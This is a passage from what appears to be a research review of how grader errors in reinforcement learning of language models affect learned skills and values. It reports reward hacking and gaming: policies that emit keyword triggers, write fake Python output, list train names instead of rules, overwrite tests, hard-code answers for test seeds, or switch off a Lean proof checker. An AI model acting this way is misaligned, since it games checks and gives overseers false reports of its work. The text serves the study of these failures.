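These results count against the strong claim that judging carries over to new situations almost automatically. They are less of a problem for the claim that judges generalize better than policies, because the study did not measure how much a policy's performance drops under the same changes. The tasks also had known answers, and a model that judges flattery might generalize better or worse than one that judges algebra.

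None of the models in the study had trained against the judges. A policy optimized against a judge is a harder test, as the overoptimization experiments showed. A judge could do well on every ordinary response from next year's models and still fail on responses from such a policy. Even under the 2024 argument, a policy might find a reward model's weak spots if it optimized against the model directly and without restraint. The claim that judges generalize well therefore applies only to ordinary responses, and it helps only if developers can keep the policy producing them.

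### Choosing among characters

Values might generalize well even if judges don't. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of people and fictional characters, because predicting what they write requires some grasp of their beliefs, aims and temperaments. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so rewarding a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

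The account explains why narrow training sometimes has surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to slip insecure code into their answers also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who plants vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training is evidence for a malicious character. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since doing what the user asked is not a sign of malice.

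Marks and colleagues also found preferences outside the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant asking for help with a dice problem, and tails meant asking for help to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, a task very unlike what it does in post-training. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, the pretrained model it came from usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

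If this account is right, a judge only needs to be reliable enough in training to pick out the right character, whose values then guide the model's behaviour in cases the judge never evaluated.

### How much information the reward must supply

A rough calculation shows why choosing a character could need much less from a judge than teaching a new skill. Suppose that a pretrained model represents a million characters, all equally plausible at first. Singling out one of them takes $\log_2 10^6$, or about 20 bits of information. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, and is right with probability $p$ each time, supplies at most

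$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per verdict, if its errors are independent. With $p = 0.8$ that is 0.28 bits, so about 72 verdicts could be enough. A judge that is right only 60% of the time supplies 0.029 bits, and the number rises to about 690. Now suppose that a skill the model lacks takes a million bits to specify. The 80% judge would have to give at least 3.6 million verdicts.

The numbers are invented, and real training is far less efficient than this ideal. A verdict rarely divides the remaining characters neatly, and many characters differ only in degree. But the gap between the two totals is so large that the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

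This argument assumes that training teaches the model new skills. Marks and colleagues report a common view among developers that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, training a skill also means selecting something already in the model, and might need as little information as training values. They cite evidence on both sides. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles do seem to acquire abilities from scratch. If most skills are selected too, the calculation still explains how a poor judge can teach values, but it gives no reason to expect values to generalize further than skills.

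### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Training adds up many verdicts, so it can favor honesty even when any single verdict is a poor guide. Suppose a judge compares honest answers with flattering ones, prefers the honest answer 60% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. The chance that honesty fails to win a majority is about 2.7% after 100 comparisons and about one in ten billion after 1,000.

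This stops working when the errors have a common cause. If each verdict has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ errors has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows if $\rho = 0$, but if $\rho = 0.1$ it never falls below a tenth of $\sigma^2$. A thousand verdicts then reduce the variance about as much as ten independent ones would.

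A judge's errors are often correlated, because it tends to make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose a judge prefers the honest answer 90% of the time on most prompts, but only 10% of the time when the user wants praise, which is the case for 30% of prompts. It is right 66% of the time overall, which is better than the 60% judge. But a policy can learn to recognise when a user wants praise, and on those prompts the judge favours flattery 90% of the time. More training data would only reinforce the flattery.

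*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a milder case. The team's reward model slightly favoured longer responses, with a correlation of only 0.06 between score and length, compared with 0.19 for another reward model. The trained policy's responses still became significantly longer, and the team suspected that the reward model's bias was the cause. However, the policy also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 53.4 to 60.4, and on school mathematics problems, from 74.2 to 80.7.

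In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that training with a learned judge can have broad benefits even though the judge is imperfect. They kept the optimizer and the number of prompts fixed while varying the kind of prompt and the reward. Training on open-ended prompts with a reward model improved conversation and also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training with a program that verifies answers improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off much lower. These are mostly capabilities, so the study doesn't show that values spread in the same way.

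On the persona account, shared errors could be worse than they look, because each one is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. The model could say that it doesn't know what they are, or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. A judge that consistently accepts such lies would therefore select for a dishonest character.

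A policy might also satisfy a judge without settling on one character. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention, even though no single character has the goal of keeping users engaged. They suspect that such a simple switching rule would not generalize well to situations very different from training. They are unsure how complete the persona account is and expect that much more post-training could make it less complete. However, they did not notice it becoming less useful as post-training grew during 2025.

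### Knowing values and being moved by them

Byrnes's main objection is that an AI can understand what people want without being robustly motivated to act on it. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty very well without being honest. Byrnes accepts that a robust motive to be helpful could guide an AI through a wide range of situations, but he doubts that training will produce a motive robust enough for the changes he expects.

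The changes Byrnes has in mind come from AIs that, without human help, generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, as scientists have done over centuries. Such an AI would keep discovering new options and new ways of thinking about old ones. Byrnes imagines a designer who gave early humans a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore, and who returns after 100,000 years to find ice cream and video games. Humans still have those drives, but the drives have led to behaviour she would never have predicted.

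Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism. People might stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as new options appear. He thinks this describes how people use AI today but doubts that it will last once AIs can make discoveries on their own. Good motives might also persist through all the changes, which he thinks is possible but not safe to assume. Or developers might do better than his imaginary designer by tying an AI's motives directly to concepts it has learned. A commenter on his essay supports this last idea and argues that goals stated as concepts carry over to new circumstances better than drives tied to sensations such as sweetness. That would favour the persona account, since a character's honesty is closer to a concept than to a taste. Byrnes leans pessimistic but says he is unsure.

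In comments from early 2025, he adds that observing existing models cannot settle the argument, because they have not yet been through the change that worries him. Those models were much weaker than current ones, and his claim would need rechecking if newer models can accumulate discoveries without human help. Like the 2022 "reality hits back" argument, his worry would apply even to values learned from a perfect checker. Smaller shifts are easier to study, and OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits tests whether trained values carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

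## The view that exploitable errors matter, whoever does the grading

A third view, from work on grader errors published in 2026, is that it matters whether the policy can find a false positive and repeat it, and makes little difference whether a program or a model does the grading. A judge that errs often may do little harm if the policy can't predict its errors, while a program with one predictable flaw can ruin a training run. Gupta and Joshi reached this conclusion, which they summarize as an error's structure mattering more than its rate, after comparing the 58 studies in their review.

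If this view is right, replacing a judge with a program helps only when it closes a loophole that the policy would have used. People who expect values to survive imperfect judges would also have to add the condition that the policy cannot trigger the judge's errors at will.

### Random error and the factor J

The case for tolerating errors starts with a short derivation. Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, and that only a response's correctness affects its chance of being misgraded. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

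$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Let a fraction $a$ of the responses in a group be correct. The group's average reward is $\rho^+ + Ja$, so a correct response scores $J(1-a)$ above the average and a wrong one scores $Ja$ below it. With a perfect grader, these gaps would be $1-a$ and $a$. Random error therefore changes the expected advantages only by multiplying them by $J$. This factor, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss and negative for a grader that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

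Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model used as a judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If the false positives are a share of the wrong responses and the false negatives a share of the correct ones, as the formula requires, $J$ is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge, so the judge passes on a little over half as much signal.

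This is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group average. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can make the judge look worse. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses in a large group is 3.3 with a perfect grader, 3.1 with the checker and 1.0 with the judge. The judge accepts about 39% of the responses to this problem, and nearly four in five of those are wrong. The update still favors correct responses, because they have an 84% chance of reward and wrong ones have a 34% chance.

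*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of accepted responses were wrong with all three types of verifier it tested. When a language model verified its own answers, its rejections were nearly always right. The paper argues that developers should not trust acceptances and rejections equally, because rewarding undetected failures along with real solutions reinforces any shortcut among the failures. If the errors are random, no shortcut is accepted more often than other wrong answers, and the damage is no greater than $J$ predicts.

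### Training on either side of zero

How much random error can training take before it stops working? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an answer from a simplified model of GRPO. If $p$ is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from $J$ is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Wrong answers therefore die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below. A noisy grader with positive $J$ slows the policy down but takes it to the same place.

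To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded its solutions with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty and ran every setting five times for 1,410 steps. They then measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt. It solved 12.8% before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
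|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ had the predicted effect. The policy still learned something from a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs, but lost nearly all of its ability when trained with one that was only slightly worse than chance. Response length may explain part of that loss. Rad and colleagues note that a failing policy may write longer responses, and responses over the length limit got no reward, which would have lowered $J$ further.

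In the two settings with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast their model converges late in training, but by that calculation the grader with no false negatives should finish sooner, and it did worse. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, may be a better explanation. At the starting success rate, the grader with only false positives accepts about 74% of responses, and $J/\sigma$ is 0.68. The grader with only false negatives accepts about 4%, and $J/\sigma$ is 1.56. In groups of eight the difference is in the same direction but smaller, since many groups contain no accepted response.

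The claim that noise never changes where training ends up has weaker support. The noisy runs were still behind when they stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim on school mathematics with two smaller Qwen models, increasing the number of attempts the policy made at each problem. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted despite the extra computation. A KL penalty also changes the theory, because training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting policy.

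Results with other models are less orderly. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, even though $J$ was zero and it should have learned nothing. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining, or the training algorithm may have amplified habits it already had. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. $J$ is a reasonable first estimate of the effect of random error, but the actual effect also depends heavily on the starting policy.

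### When the error depends on the response

Real graders rarely make mistakes at random, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) criticizes the random-error model for this reason. The best evidence on what difference non-random errors make comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They used long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that they could always know the correct answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with 64 sums per step and four attempts at each sum. With an accurate checker, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

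The researchers then built errors into the checker, one type at a time, and tracked true accuracy alongside the reward:

- **Random errors:** the checker wrongly accepted or rejected responses with a fixed probability of 20% or 50%.
- **Format:** it rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting.
- **Language:** it rejected correct answers written in English.
- **Near misses:** it accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one.
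- **Keywords:** it accepted any response that contained a particular word.

Random errors and false negatives only delayed learning. When the checker rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned to add almost as well as they would have with an accurate checker. Even the language error, which at first rejected nearly every correct answer, did no lasting damage. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The true-positive rate started near zero in these runs, and so did $J$, so under the random-error theory the models should have made no progress.

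The models stopped improving when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer they gave, so most groups had equal rewards throughout and the models had almost nothing to learn from. They did not get worse, because getting a nearly right answer still takes some arithmetic.

The two keyword errors had quite different results. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy began its responses with that word, worked through the sum as usual, and levelled off at 64.3% correct, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi's review. When the keyword was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. The policy began to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, rather than adding the word to a normal answer. The grader had the same flaw in both cases, but only "python" came with a habit that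 replaced the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues trace this difference to how good the responses containing the trigger are. Their measure, the conditional advantage, is the average

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[A^* \mid \text{the response contains the trigger}\big],$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage a response would have under a perfect grader. Suppose the policy gets 20% of its sums right. In a large group, a perfect grader would give a correct response an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If responses with the trigger are right 40% of the time, $C$ is +0.5. If they are right 5% of the time, it is about −0.38.

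The researchers repeated the experiment with a range of short phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative $C$ led to collapse. Phrases with a positive $C$ tended to produce a plateau, even when they were rare, because the policy picked them up while learning to answer correctly. Rare phrases with a negative $C$ mostly disappeared before the policy could learn to use them.

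The initial error rate does not predict this well. Training could collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. The checker made fewer mistakes, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Errors on both sides had roughly cancelled out, whereas errors on one side seem to have trained the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

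They also tried switching to an accurate checker every so often. Using it in one step out of ten was enough to make learning delayed rather than plateaued, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger that the faulty grading had taught it, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

Knowing the error rates may not be enough to correct for the errors, either. Some methods adjust the training update to compensate for a known rate of false positives or false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true rates. No study in their review had tested these corrections against an error that the policy could exploit.

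### Which loophole the policy finds first

The arithmetic experiments gave each checker a single artificial loophole, but a real judge can have many. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which loopholes a policy would exploit. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. The researchers took 14 kinds of worthless response that earlier work had shown could fool such judges, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare assertions that the answer is correct and text written as an instruction to the grader.

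A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes tries and that sometimes works. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the exposure of a pattern as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, here 256, and propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern. Exposure is the number of times per step that the pattern should earn a reward at the start of training. Suppose one pattern makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time, while another makes up 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time. Their exposures are 3.1 and 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more easily fooled by the other.

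The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated the amounts so that every pattern appeared at every level. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward.

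They did this 36 times with seven judges, and in 12 of the runs the policy came to exploit a pattern. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12, and the highest propensity in two. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Other researchers had fine-tuned one of the judges, a small reasoning model, to verify answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), yet on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading real answers and much more likely to accept some of the worthless ones. But policies never exploited xVerify, a judge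 with only half a billion parameters, which accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. So a model judge is not necessarily exploitable, even if it is small.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was none in the 12 runs on easier problems, although the judges accepted worthless responses equally often there. GRPO may explain the difference, because it gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses to the same problem are rewarded. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of responses to easy ones, so a rewarded response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty might not be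 the whole explanation. But the pattern fits Greenblatt's experience that deployed models cheat mostly on tasks they find very difficult.

Lyu and colleagues made further predictions before running ten more experiments. In four, they used a rule to block one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the next winner in three. In the two runs where they blocked the previous winner, this delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps, which gives some support to Karpathy's pessimism about patching judges one example at a time. In the other six experiments, they planted just two patterns, which together made up no more than 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the pairs so that exposure would give a different prediction from one of its two components, and exposure predicted the winner correctly every time.

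These experiments show which loophole a policy finds first when it already has some tendency to try several, but they are much weaker evidence of how often policies find loopholes unaided. In the three runs without planted patterns, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review found exploitation without planting any patterns. In one, five out of ten runs against the same judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses that became fixed within about 170 steps. In another, 94% of the policy's outputs became a short phrase introducing reasoning that never followed. Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" was probably not a freak accident, but it wasn't inevitable either if half of ten runs with the same set-up avoided collapse.

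### Policies that game programs

If exploitability is what matters, policies should learn to game programs in much the same way. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, using puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and their carriages, and is told which trains go east and which go west. It must then state a general rule, such as "trains with a red carriage go east". The checker is a program that runs the rule and checks whether it sorts every train correctly.

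An answer can pass without giving a rule if it lists the eastbound trains by name. The checker accepts the list because the list sorts the trains correctly. In a narrow sense the checker makes no mistake, since it tests exactly what its designers wrote. The error is in the specification, which requires an answer to sort these trains correctly but not to explain why they go where they go.

Helff and colleagues caught this by renaming the trains and running the same answer again, which breaks a list but not a real rule. Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano used such shortcuts 368 times, including on 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium one and more than 80 at the highest, so thinking for longer gave it more chances to find the shortcut. The full GPT-5 model used four. Some answers looked like rules but were still lists, written as a long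 series of alternatives that each named one particular carriage.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any model that they believed had not been trained on verifiable rewards. That comparison is suggestive but weak, because OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so they had to presume it. Two of the three open OLMo models that did have such training also used no shortcuts. The third, OLMo 3.1, had more of this training than its predecessor and used 13 shortcuts.

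Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, varying only the checker. With the original checker, the reward and the true score rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the true score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With a checker that renamed the trains first, the gap stayed near zero. Both checkers were deterministic programs, but only the original had a false positive that the policy could reliably produce.

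Policies can also tamper with a grading program instead of satisfying it. Gupta and Joshi describe coding tasks in which the policy could overwrite the tests that graded it. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first trained six models to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests, two of the six were cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. A few bad examples can thus be enough for a policy to learn to use a loophole, which looks like the effect of propensity that Lyu and colleagues found with judges.

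A program's false positives can also be nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding problems whose tests let some incorrect programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the faulty tests inflated the reward during training but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. The errors kept recurring on the same problems rather than occurring at random. But a policy can't choose which problem it gets, and a mistake that passes one test suite usually won't pass the next, whereas the list of trains works on every puzzle of its kind.

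### Why a rising reward proves little

In a real training run, nobody knows the true score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what a developer can learn without it. The paper assumes a fixed grader that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of responses at first, and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but half of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 points, while the share of correct responses has fallen from 40% to 35%.

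Two effects determine whether wrong responses make up a growing share of the accepted ones. First, accepted errors contribute to the training update in proportion to how common they are, which tends to make them more common still. Second, learning to give correct responses can make the errors more or less likely, depending on how similarly the policy represents the two. If the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones are even stronger in the errors, progress on the task will make the errors more likely too.

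Moya and colleagues then prove that the training record alone is not enough to detect the problem. Two tasks can have the same prompts, starting policy and grader, even though every response the grader accepts is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the responses, rewards and updates follow the same probabilities in both tasks. No monitor that relies on those records can tell the tasks apart. A person who reads the responses can, but only by using knowledge that the grader lacked.

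They demonstrated this with a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a misleading hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. The researchers had first trained the model on a mixture that included correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test problems, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. When they also checked a random quarter of the accepted responses against the full answer and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct.

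The proof applies to judges as well as programs, and it matters more for values than for arithmetic. An auditor can quickly check a string of digits, but to audit a judge of honesty, the developer needs a more reliable source of truth about honesty than the judge. The developer may have used the judge because no such source was available at the necessary scale.

### What these experiments leave out about values

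The same ideas could apply to values. Suppose a judge rewards any response that mentions uncertainty. At first, the responses that do so are probably more honest than average, so the habit has a positive conditional advantage. But the policy might learn to add a disclaimer to everything. The judge would then reward every response, and honesty would stop improving. A judge that rewards agreement with the user would be more dangerous, because agreeing often conflicts with honesty, so training could make the policy less honest than it was before.

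Another reason for concern is that a policy may already be prone to the behavior a judge wrongly rewards. The policy in Lyu and colleagues' study almost never produced gibberish or fake instructions until the researchers trained it to. Flattery, overconfidence and tidy summaries of unfinished work are all common in human writing, so a pretrained model is likely to produce them often. In an invented example where a tenth of 256 responses flatter the user and the judge wrongly approves 30% of those, flattery would earn nearly eight undeserved rewards at every step. Nobody has shown that the threshold Lyu and colleagues found for mathematics applies to anything else, but a judge could reject all gibberish and still make errors that an ordinary policy would exploit from the start of training.

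None of the main experiments tested this. Rad and colleagues counted working programs, Egashira and colleagues counted correct sums, and Lyu and colleagues looked for worthless answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. Helff and colleagues came closest to studying character, since some of their models disguised a list as a rule, but they too scored answers to logic puzzles. The wider literature has the same bias. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, that most of the tasks were mathematical, and that few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

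The researchers also measured what happened on the kind of problem the policy had trained on. The policy that learned to write fake Python became useless at sums, but nobody checked whether it had also become more willing to invent results in a medical or legal conversation. If it had not, its training would have damaged a skill without affecting its values. A grader with no exploitable errors can still leave a policy with the wrong goal, as happened with the agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. Exploitability can therefore explain why training against a particular grader goes wrong, but only tests in new situations can show whether the resulting behaviour spreads to them.

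## How accurate checkers and judges are in practice

The argument that noisy judges make values brittle assumes that a checker's verdicts stay close to their target and a judge's don't. Audits of both kinds of grader on fixed sets of responses support this assumption for mathematics, at least for false positives, but much less so for code.

### Matching answers to a key

An answer matcher's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, had models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels and agreed with nearly all. On the responses of a 32-billion-parameter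 reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher, and their average recalls were 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93.

Most of the correct answers they rejected were in an unexpected form. For example, one answer key gave an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°, and another used the binomial coefficient symbol where the model wrote out the formula. On general science questions, where answers vary more, precision stayed at 0.98 or above but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

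An exact checker's accuracy depends heavily on how a developer sets it up. *Where the Verifier Fails* reports an audit that rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, then had four checkers compare each rewrite with the original. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. Two of the four were configurations of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrongful rejections in the library's default configuration for mathematical notation, so a full stop after the answer could be enough to lose the reward. Models don't produce these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for a real training run. But they show that two papers can use the same library and still have exact checkers that accept very different answers.

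The audit also found a checker that gave false positives because it accepted any number within 0.01% of the key. When the key was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. This is a naturally occurring example of the near-miss error that stopped Egashira and colleagues' models from improving, though it affects only problems with large answers.

### Running tests on code

Unit tests more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. The best-known audits use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where a patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human-written fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the human fix. On 11 of 49 tasks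 (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the human fix. One of these patches applied encryption settings only to the exact file names that appear in the test.

An earlier version of the audit reported a figure of 28.6%, and other papers still quote something close to that. The figure fell because, in three of the tasks, the only patch that passed turned out to be the correct fix. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, beat the tests on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs, or 32.0% when Rajan did not show it the first lines of the human fix. The 32.0% figure is closer to training conditions, where the policy doesn't see the solution. Some of the patches may also be legitimate alternatives. If we count only patches that differ from the human fix on a case described in the issue, the rate is 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

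These rates are for a model that is trying to cheat. Rajan also sampled patches from runs where the model had not been asked to cheat, using three public training sets that kept patches if they passed their tests. Model reviewers judged 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% of the sampled patches to be wrong fixes. One patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Tests therefore let through many more wrong fixes than policies have so far exploited, and further optimization pressure could lead policies to find the rest.

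Counting false positives is itself error-prone. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and compared those tests with a larger suite of about 105 per problem. During training, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. An audit of all of them confirmed real bugs in only 47.6% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The share was 45% and 63% for two other model families. A stricter suite has faults of its own, which can roughly double the apparent number of false positives. It was fairly predictable which problems' tests would reward wrong programs during training, since they were mostly the ones that had passed wrong programs before training (rank correlation 0.80).

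Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. At least 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. Because models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests, the sample contains more of them than a random one would.

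OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because they are too weak. The benchmark's maintainers then repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found a way past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Having a model write more tests doesn't easily solve the problem, because 61.9% of the extra tests written by Rajan's model failed on the correct fix.

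Even fair tests don't check everything people want from a solution. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the figure is better evidence of what passing a test suite proves than of what the agents could do.

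### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's weak point is the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) used automatic checks to flag 4,833 possible defects in five collections of Lean problems. A program could certify 398 of them as faults. Some statements had counterexamples and so could not be proved, which makes a prover look worse than it is. Others were vacuous, meaning they were true for reasons unrelated to the intended problem, which makes a prover look better than it is.

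The problem grows when a model also translates the mathematics into Lean. In one example from *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a file defines "congruent number" as `True` and still compiles. Another file has faithful definitions and states half of the theorem correctly, but omits the other half. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight translation systems and found that the share of translations that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that were also faithful. In the worst case, 87.2% compiled and 57.7% were also faithful.

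A language model decided which translations were faithful, and it agreed with human reviewers 91.5% of the time. Even a proof checker, the strictest checker available, can thus depend on a judge's earlier decisions. A policy that writes both the statement and the proof can choose an easy statement every time, whereas a policy given statements that people wrote in advance can only benefit from defects that happen to be in them. The software around the proof checker also needs protection, since one of Rajan's attackers got a Lean proof accepted by switching off the part that checks it.

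### Judges that see the right answer

Huang and colleagues gave several small language models the answer key and had them grade the same mathematics responses as the rule-based checkers. Qwen2.5-7B was about as good as the best rule-based checkers, with a precision of 0.98 to 0.997 and a recall of 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the dataset. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to grade answers matched that precision and had a recall of 0.96 to 0.98.

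High precision can be misleading, however, because it depends on how often the policy is right. If a fraction $a$ of responses are correct, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,(1-\rho^-)}{a\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\,\rho^+}.$$

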